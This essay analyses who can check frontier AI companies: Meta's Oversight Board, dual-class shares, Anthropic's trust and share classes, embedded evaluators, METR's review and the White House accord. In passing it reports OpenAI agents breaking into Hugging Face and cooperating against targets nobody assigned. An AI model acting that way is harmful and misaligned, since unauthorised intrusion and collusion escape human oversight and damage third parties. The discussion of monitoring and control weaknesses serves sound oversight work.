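Google was in a difficult position, because a council without conservatives would have drawn complaints from conservatives. But the way the council ended matters more than the dispute over its membership. Google had appointed the members, had given them no legal standing, and could abolish the council with a blog post. A body that a company can dissolve in a week and a half is unlikely to stop the company from doing something it badly wants to do.

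### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, is much better protected. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and they judge whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. Meta funds the board through a trust so that the company can't simply cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022.

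The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Zuckerberg agreed to give the board this power to overrule the company, although no law required him to. On wider policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject.

Some of the board's recommendations have worked. In 2024 it criticised Meta's rules on manipulated media as incoherent, and Meta began to label far more AI-generated images and videos. But the limits of its influence became clear in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. That April the board complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", a criticism that proponents of equal voting quote in Meta's proxy statement. Meta did not reverse the changes.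 Zuckerberg could rewrite the rules that the board applied when it ruled on individual posts.

The Oversight Board's binding power also covers only content on Meta's platforms. It had no say over whether Meta should release a model, or over what a chatbot could tell a child in a private conversation. A similar board for AI would need authority over releases and internal tests, and would have to see the evidence before the company made a decision, rather than after a complaint. A trust like the one that funds the Oversight Board could pay for it. But a founder might not agree to be bound on such decisions, because delaying a model costs far more than restoring a post.

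### Long-term vision and share returns

Defenders of founder control usually argue that it protects companies from impatient investors. Meta's board tells shareholders that the structure lets it "focus on the long term" and cites studies that found such structures don't harm performance. Defenders hope that a founder would use this freedom to delay a dangerous AI model.

In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in mainland China and gave up most of its business there. Co-founder Sergey Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, had pressed for the decision, and investors could not stop it. But Google's founders still had control in February 2025, when the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

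Zuckerberg's clearest recent use of his freedom from investors was to spend faster. According to proponents of equal voting, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 because investors were alarmed by its AI spending. A chief executive without voting control might have cut back, but Zuckerberg did not have to, and Meta kept building. Founder control lets a leader ignore investors, but here the investors wanted restraint, if only for financial reasons. The argument that founder control serves the long term depends on a founder who wants to go slowly, which is an odd thing to assume about Zuckerberg or Musk, even if one rejects Hinton's harsher remarks about them.

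Dual-class structures, which can give founders more votes per share than other investors, used to be rare among American technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 that listed in 2025 had one (*Initial Public Offerings*, 2026). Across all industries, the figure was 41% that year, against about 10% for the whole period since 1980. Anthropic also plans to adopt a dual-class structure, with a founders' share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

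Ritter calculated what an investor would have earned by buying at the end of the first day of trading and holding for three years. He then compared each company with an established one of similar size and valuation.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
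| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The large gap among technology companies counts against the view that founder control is simply bad for investors, but it doesn't establish that the extra votes caused the returns. A founder with an unusually promising company can demand terms that a weaker one couldn't get, so the better companies may have ended up with dual-class shares. Averages like these can also depend on a few enormous successes. Ritter's figures cover only three years, so for Meta, which listed in 2012, they end in 2015. That is a short time to judge a structure whose main danger is that a founder stays in charge too long.

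A more basic problem with using share returns to judge who should oversee AI is that they measure what happens to shareholders. A company's harm to other people counts only if the company ends up paying for it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs the rest of the world $5 trillion. The shareholders can lose no more than the company's whole value, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and they come out at least $10 billion ahead on average. Everyone else has an expected loss of $50 billion.

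In 99 cases out of 100 the accident doesn't happen, and the early release appears in the data as a good return. A company that took this gamble every year would probably look excellent for decades. Nobody could distinguish it from a careful, well-run company using a three-year average.

The remedy critics favour most is to let founders' extra votes expire. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American shareholders, recommends a seven-year phase-out. If the seven years had started when each company listed, Page and Brin would have lost their extra votes in 2011 and Zuckerberg his in 2019. Investors could then have dismissed a chief executive who wasted their money or exposed them to ruinous fines. But they would have gained from the early release in the example just as a founder would, so an expiry date would make Zuckerberg and Musk answerable to their shareholders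 but not to the people who would bear most of the risk.

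## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and a share that keeps founders in control

A majority of the ordinary shareholder vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023 and whose trustees own no stock in the company, chooses the other four. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it also gave its seven founders a special share that carries just over half of the general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board, are two of the founders.

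Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, on 26 October. On 17 November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A day later Anthropic (2026) raised the number to 980 million and the price to $83. The banks that managed the sale then used an option to buy more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares when Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November. The voting terms stayed the same, apart from a small change in when the company would create a class of shares for employees.

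### The trust and its trustees

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a child too young to manage an inheritance. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls Anthropic's trust a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose instead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as helping to ensure that the company responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. Those goals include the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

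A trust without beneficiaries has nobody who would naturally complain if the trustees neglected their job. The trustees are supposed to restrain the company and its larger stockholders, but according to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, the company and groups of those stockholders are among those who may enforce the trust agreement.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security. Ben Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that the newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, who also advises the government on national security.

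Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. These rules make it hard for the founders or investors to pack the trust with allies, but they also mean that a like-minded group of trustees could stay in office as long as it wanted.

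Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Their lack of safety experience matters less if the question is whether a chief executive has misled his directors, which a former central banker is well placed to judge. But the trustees would need experts of their own to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

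The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. In 2023 it could choose one of five, and it has had the right to choose four of seven only since February 2026. The company must also warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or transferring a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026). *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* notes that under an earlier charter the trust got five days' notice of such a transfer.

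Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. To stop most model releases, though, it would have to act through the directors it elects, because Anthropic's safety framework doesn't normally require the trustees' approval.

Outsiders know little about how the trustees use any of this. loops found that Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement as of 7 October. The trustees comment publicly once a year, in about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the rest of the report, Anthropic assesses its own progress towards five goals it chose.

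### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter separates voting rights from financial rights more thoroughly than the charters of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. Three of Anthropic's five share classes carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders personally | General matters, one vote per share, with 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
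| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total; this includes three of the seven directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | The other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

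In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The votes insulate them almost completely. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

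Founders with ten votes per share need to own about 9% of a company to control it, but the Class F share has no such minimum. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore owned roughly a tenth of it before the listing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. They may also keep influence over the shares they give away, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

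Giving away the money weakens the financial motive for haste but doesn't remove it. At the offer price each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so a founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion that depended on Anthropic's success.

Most of the founders must agree before they can use the Class F share as a bloc. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so public shareholders decide the result. Suppose three founders support a candidate for the board, two oppose her and two abstain, while the public votes 70% to 30% against her. The Class F votes then also split 70–30 against her, and she loses.

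The Class F share expires only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave without giving ordinary shareholders control, and two of the remaining three could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote.

### If the trust's directors wanted a new chief executive

Imagine that the trustees conclude that Amodei has misled them about a dangerous model, and that the other founders stand by him.

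1. The trustees make sure that all four of their directors are willing to act, and replace any who are not. The founders have no vote on this. According to Zinner, however, one of the four seats comes with an additional approval requirement, so the trustees may not be able to fill all of them freely.

2. The board votes on whether to dismiss him. A board normally decides by majority, so four votes out of seven are enough, even if the two Amodeis and the third director chosen by the general vote all object.

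3. The founders go to the shareholders. Their 50.1% lets them fill three seats on the board, including the one Amodei already holds, but it doesn't let them remove the trust's four directors.

If the trust won, Amodei would lose his job but stay on the board. Zuckerberg, in the same position, could replace the directors who dismissed him.

The trust can win this way only if its seats are full. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. The three remaining trust directors, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, could no longer outvote the other three board members. The charter at the time gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote about his own job. A motion to dismiss him would therefore have failed if the vote split three to three. For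 about five months, the trust's directors could remove the chief executive only if they persuaded a director the trust had not chosen.

Winning a vote to dismiss Anthropic's leaders might not settle the matter either, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Anthropic depends on companies that both supply its computing power and finance it. Rijo reports that Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets. A dismissal that drove away customers could therefore cost Anthropic funding just when its new leaders needed it. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

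### If the founders wanted to change the trust

Suppose the founders decide that the trustees are an obstacle, perhaps because the directors those trustees elected have just voted to dismiss Amodei.

1. The founders try to abolish the Class T share. Under the charter in force before the listing, turning it into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The trustees refuse, and 50.1% of the general vote is no help.

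2. The founders look for a way to overrule the trustees without their consent. Anthropic always left one open. On its own page about the arrangement, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it called the relevant provisions a failsafe and said they required a large supermajority of stockholders. Fortune (2026) described the same power, before the listing, as a "kill switch" for investors.

3. The founders ask the staff for support. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That is presumably among the "limited matters" on which Class E shares can vote.

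If enough employees agree, the founders win. If they don't, the trust keeps its powers and Amodei stays out.

The employees would therefore decide the most serious dispute the company could have. OpenAI's employees had no formal say in 2023 and prevailed by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's can use a vote. A vote is better in some ways, because nobody has to resign and the company doesn't have to come close to collapse to reveal how much support each side has.

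It also means that trustees considering dismissing Amodei must first consider whether the staff would back him. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might side with trustees who had good evidence of danger. But they chose to work for the founders, whom they see every week, and few will have met a trustee. Their Class E shares give them no financial stake, but the ordinary stock that many AI employees receive as pay does. The employees are a check on the founders in roughly the way OpenAI's employees were a check on its board, and they have the same financial interest in growth.

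### The pledge to pause

The trust's first important test came before any of this was in place. Anthropic's 2023 safety framework had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep the risks under control. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It made the usual argument that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, and added that a company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

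The trust gained the right to elect most of the directors that same month. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasoning, which a person who cared only about humanity could accept, or they may have disagreed and decided not to fight. No public record shows which, and this is a serious defect in a body whose value to outsiders depends on its willingness to say no.

Dropping the pledge also made the trust's job harder. Under the pledge, the company had to stop if a model had become dangerous enough and the safeguards weren't ready. Trustees could ask fairly definite questions about both conditions, and directors who let the company continue when both were met were breaking a promise. Trustees now have to ask whether going ahead is better for humanity on balance, given what rivals might do, and reasonable people can disagree about that for almost any model.

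Scholars interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) had a similar worry about the company's legal purpose. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. She also doubted that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" were well placed to judge what is good for humanity.

The prospectus gives investors little reason to expect a costly pause, despite Amodei's call in September for an industry-wide slowdown. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside experts who assess its risks from inside the company) whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do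 so.

Anthropic could probably stop training new models for a year and still pay its bills, particularly as customers would keep paying for the existing ones. Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner estimates that the share sales added about $117 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after 30 September. A long pause seems much harder to afford, because its commitments come to roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing, and only rapid growth would pay for that.

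A company that can afford to pause may still be right that pausing is useless unless its rivals pause too. But its case then rests on the argument about rivals, and it should not also claim that it can't afford to pause.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitments. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk.

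The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. By signing, a safety researcher may mean that Anthropic takes unacceptable risks, while an accelerationist may mean only that it is no better than its competitors and should stop claiming otherwise. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many people distrust Anthropic's reputation than of how dangerous the company is.

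The two specific complaints are stronger than the headcount. Anthropic did drop the commitments, and its prospectus includes a plan to have AI build better AI. Whether that makes it hypocritical depends on its February argument that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful companies. If that is true, Anthropic can consistently warn against a race, ask for a rule that stops everyone, and keep racing until there is one. This position is also its best reply to the statement, and its Public Benefit Report lists safety practices "backstopped by law" among its goals.

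If Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, however, its safety culture makes no difference to whether it builds self-improving AI. That culture can still affect how carefully the company tests a model, which is what its ratings mostly reflect. Anthropic may well be safer than its competitors, but its industry-leading grade from the Future of Life Institute in July was only a C+. In its October review, METR agreed with the company that current risks were low, though mainly because the models were still limited.

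Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic set its price that day above the range it had advertised a day earlier, and the shares closed on Friday at $88.91.

### A mission, or the people who believe in it

Anthropic's structure protects both its founders and its mission from outside investors. Speaking to ABC News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept such a high offer even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company.

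Anthropic's directors have more freedom. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim by shareholders of MPower Financing, another public benefit corporation, whose directors had let two lenders take control. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that directors of such a company do not have to seek the highest price when they sell it. The law protects them if, among other conditions, they inform themselves and have no personal stake in the decision. A court that defers to directors in this way will also defer to careless ones, so it matters more who chooses them.

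The Class F share may also protect the trust. Shareholders who were tired of caution could have ended the trust's powers with a large enough majority. Outside investors now have less than half the general vote, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that nobody can outvote the founders. Investors who wanted to weaken the trust would probably need the founders' help.

The mission has much less protection against the founders. Anthropic argues that it doesn't need much. A draft of the filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan. This reverses the character argument by reasoning that the founders should have the power because they are good people.

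Some evidence supports this. The founders have promised most of their wealth to charity, and under their leadership Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over how its model would be used. But sincere founders can still talk themselves into a risk when a slower rival would take their place, and the February decision is at least compatible with that. The founders also chose to do these good deeds themselves. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally requested a delay to a model and got it, but there is no comparable public example of Anthropic's trust making the company do something that the founders opposed.

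For now, the arrangement mostly protects the seven founders' judgement about what the mission requires. The trust can overrule that judgement if its four seats are full, its directors are united and the staff don't take the founders' side. The trust's position should improve as founders leave, because the Class F share will eventually disappear and the Class T share has no end date. But the founders could stay for decades, and the decisions that worry Hinton most may come long before they leave.

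## The pledges of September 2026: outside evaluators and the White House accord

Directors and trustees get most of their information about a company from its managers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent experts inside to investigate directly. At the end of the month, six companies signed a statement on safety at the White House. Neither promise gives anyone outside a company the power to stop it.

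### A resignation, an essay and the replies

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September he resigned from Anthropic, saying that the companies were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues pair his warning with one from a colleague who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment work, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The percentage is a personal judgement, like Hinton's, but the remark about the plan is harder to dismiss, because Hubinger would know if there was one and had no obvious reason to make his employer look worse than it is.

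On 12 September, days after Coxon left, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had cooperated against targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

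He saw little point in the pause some people demanded in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, whom every frontier company would admit on much the same terms as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products. He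 also says that "pacing" doesn't mean halting training, so he was asking for much less than the pause proposed in 2023.

Altman agreed and made the same commitment about evaluators. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him saying that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and careful safety arguments take time. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was right, though the details needed work. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

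Only Altman's reply obliged anyone to do anything soon. Musk's three-word reply didn't commit xAI to anything. If OpenAI doesn't admit evaluators, the evaluators will notice and can say so.

### What an embedded evaluator can do

For years, companies have let outsiders test their models. Testers usually get a few weeks with a model that is nearly ready for release. They see what the model does, but not how the company trained it or what worries the staff. Embedded evaluators would have an office, an access badge and a company laptop. Under Amodei's plan, they would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

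If OpenAI had had such a team in 2026, an evaluator could have talked both to the engineers who saw the agents' message board in May and to the leaders who handled the July outage. She might have connected the two events and asked why the tests were continuing, or she might have missed the connection, as OpenAI's own staff did.

Anthropic decides what goes into its own safety reports, and even an honest company can leave out important things. Amodei himself gives this reason for wanting outside evaluators, and it is a better one than any single incident. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that the reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

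A week after the essay, more than 100 experts, including Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent evaluators in every frontier company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the letter. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that, under the letter's proposal, the evaluators would review AI systems, any real-world harm they cause, and how companies train, deploy and oversee their models and run their safeguards. The Forum has an interest in the proposal, since its members would presumably do much of this work.

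One signatory, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, used to lead an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic. He said that companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks, and that evaluators need deep access, protection from retaliation and freedom from political capture. A company that dislikes a critical report can retaliate simply by answering the evaluator's next request for data more slowly, or by choosing a different evaluator next year.

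*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's offer as permanent, but it is still a promise the company made to itself. Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause also had no end date, and the company dropped it after less than three years.

Even if a company cooperated fully, outside evaluators would have too much material to read. At five minutes per transcript, five evaluators working full time would need more than a year to read the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched after the Hugging Face attack. They would have to search with software instead, and if they used the company's own model, they would be relying on the kind of system they were there to evaluate.

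In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law that would require them at every frontier company, along with risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. It is too early to know whether embedding evaluators changes a company's decisions.

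### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 20 October review gives a better idea of what outsiders can discover. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the part of the report on high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

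METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert who read the whole public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, which is the strongest argument I know for giving outsiders access.

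The review has limits too. Readers can't see the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's account of them. The review appeared about three months after the date it assessed, which is a long time if AI is advancing as fast as Amodei says. Its reassurance is also temporary, because a model that is safe mainly for lack of ability becomes less safe as it improves. Finally, METR could not order Anthropic to strengthen its monitoring, and even if it had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would still have decided what to do.

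### What a bank supervisor can do

Amodei offers bank supervision as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison works well for access, but bank supervisors also have powers that go far beyond it.

| | Embedded evaluator | American bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets them in | The company, by a promise it can withdraw | The law |
| Who employs them | An outside organisation, often a nonprofit | A public agency |
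| What they can order | Nothing | Repairs by a deadline, a halt to an activity, the removal of an executive |
| What they can do if the company ignores them | Publish, as far as their agreement permits, or leave | Impose fines, go to court and, in the end, help close the bank |

Some of these agencies are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, but the fees are compulsory, and a bank can't dismiss an examiner whose findings it dislikes. An examiner usually starts with a written finding that the bank must deal with, and the agency moves to formal orders and penalties if the bank doesn't. The written finding is more effective because the bank knows what comes next.

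In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. For more than seven years, Wells Fargo went on serving its customers but couldn't expand while its rivals did. This is probably the closest banking has come to the "pacing" Amodei wants. The limit didn't require the other banks' agreement, and a public authority judged when the company had done enough.

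Supervisors don't always use their powers, however. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and a Federal Reserve review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough. Examiners who work inside a bank are also more easily captured by it. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request and found that its examiners were too deferential to the firms they oversaw. AI evaluators face a similar danger, because they belong to the same small profession as the people they assess and may later want to work for the same companies.

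### Three measures and their weak points

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would bring AI oversight closer to the banking model.

They want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Afterwards it would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary that withheld the challengers' names but identified anyone who overrode a warning.

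In June, responders at OpenAI advised that there was no need to stop a suspicious test. Under this system, someone would have had to sign that decision and might have examined it more carefully, but only if the company had recognised it as consequential. Recording only releases would miss choices like this one, but if staff must record every small choice, nobody will read the records. The paper also concedes that when a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". At Meta or SpaceX, Zuckerberg or Musk would often sign the largest decisions, and neither could lose his job over them.

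The second measure is a supervisor with the authority to stop work. According to the paper, an outsider at most AI companies today "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". A supervisor who will be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay will probably stop too much, while one who depends on the company for access or money will stop too little. If the supervisor had authority over only one company, that company's competitors would also gain an advantage, so it would have a good reason to refuse.

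The third measure is to publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and a proper check takes three. One team checking the models in turn can check at most four of the six built each year, so the backlog grows by at least two a year. The published figures would make this visible. But a company can shorten its checking time by checking less, or by handing the work to another AI system whose judgement nobody has tested, so the figures mean little unless someone outside the company decides what counts as a check.

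The paper proposes that companies for now only publish how they make these decisions, with contracts and then laws to follow. In support, it examines fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to automatic halts on stock exchanges, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the survey probably misses rules that began the same way and failed. It is therefore encouraging evidence that a small rule can grow into a large institution, but weaker evidence that this usually happens.

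### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't only about machines cleverer than people. He ordered federal agencies to adopt the name the same day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

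The text fills one page. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes most of it. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
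2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the text allows for the measures to become law eventually but creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

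The request in the fourth layer goes beyond what some signatories had promised before. In June neither Google DeepMind's nor xAI's safety framework named a board committee that could intervene in a release. But SpaceX could meet the request with directors who don't work at the company but owe their seats to Musk's votes. None of the four layers provides for sending the reports past the board to the government or the public. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, Zuckerberg also described auditors as reporting to company boards.

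None of the layers limits how fast a company may go, which may be why Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign.

The design closely resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee that hears from them. American companies already had versions of all these in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding enormous debts. Congress then made chief executives certify their companies' accounts under threat of prison, gave board committees the job of hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The accord has the earlier layers of checking but not the penalties that Congress added.

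*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for auditors too, because otherwise careless firms will undercut those that do the work properly. Auditors have an interest in such rules, but the danger is real. The accord lets an AI company choose its own examiner, much as American lenders could once choose between federal regulators that depended on their fees. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to be sold to Bank of America, and Congress later abolished the regulator.

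### Does a voluntary promise help?

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had made similar promises to President Biden in 2023, when they said they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those commitments, and the companies earned about half the available marks on average. In 2024, companies including xAI promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Most did, though xAI finished its framework months late. Voluntary promises have therefore produced tests and documents that might not otherwise exist, but companies have kept the promises unevenly and changed the parts that became burdensome.

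*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, since safety is how a company earns trust. That is true of failures that customers can see, but less true of risks that they can't observe or that fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

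The accord's speed gives its defenders a better argument. The companies signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas a law might take years and be out of date by the time it took effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began by agreement among banks and only later became law. A published text gives employees, journalists and investors something specific to ask about. It may also have some legal force, because American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements. But it would be hard to prove in court that a company's controls were not "robust".

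Amodei called the accord only "a start". In his second essay, he explains how he thinks voluntary steps spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but safety frameworks did spread through the industry in roughly this way after 2023. Companies can also imitate retreats, and Anthropic was not alone in backing away from its pledge to pause.

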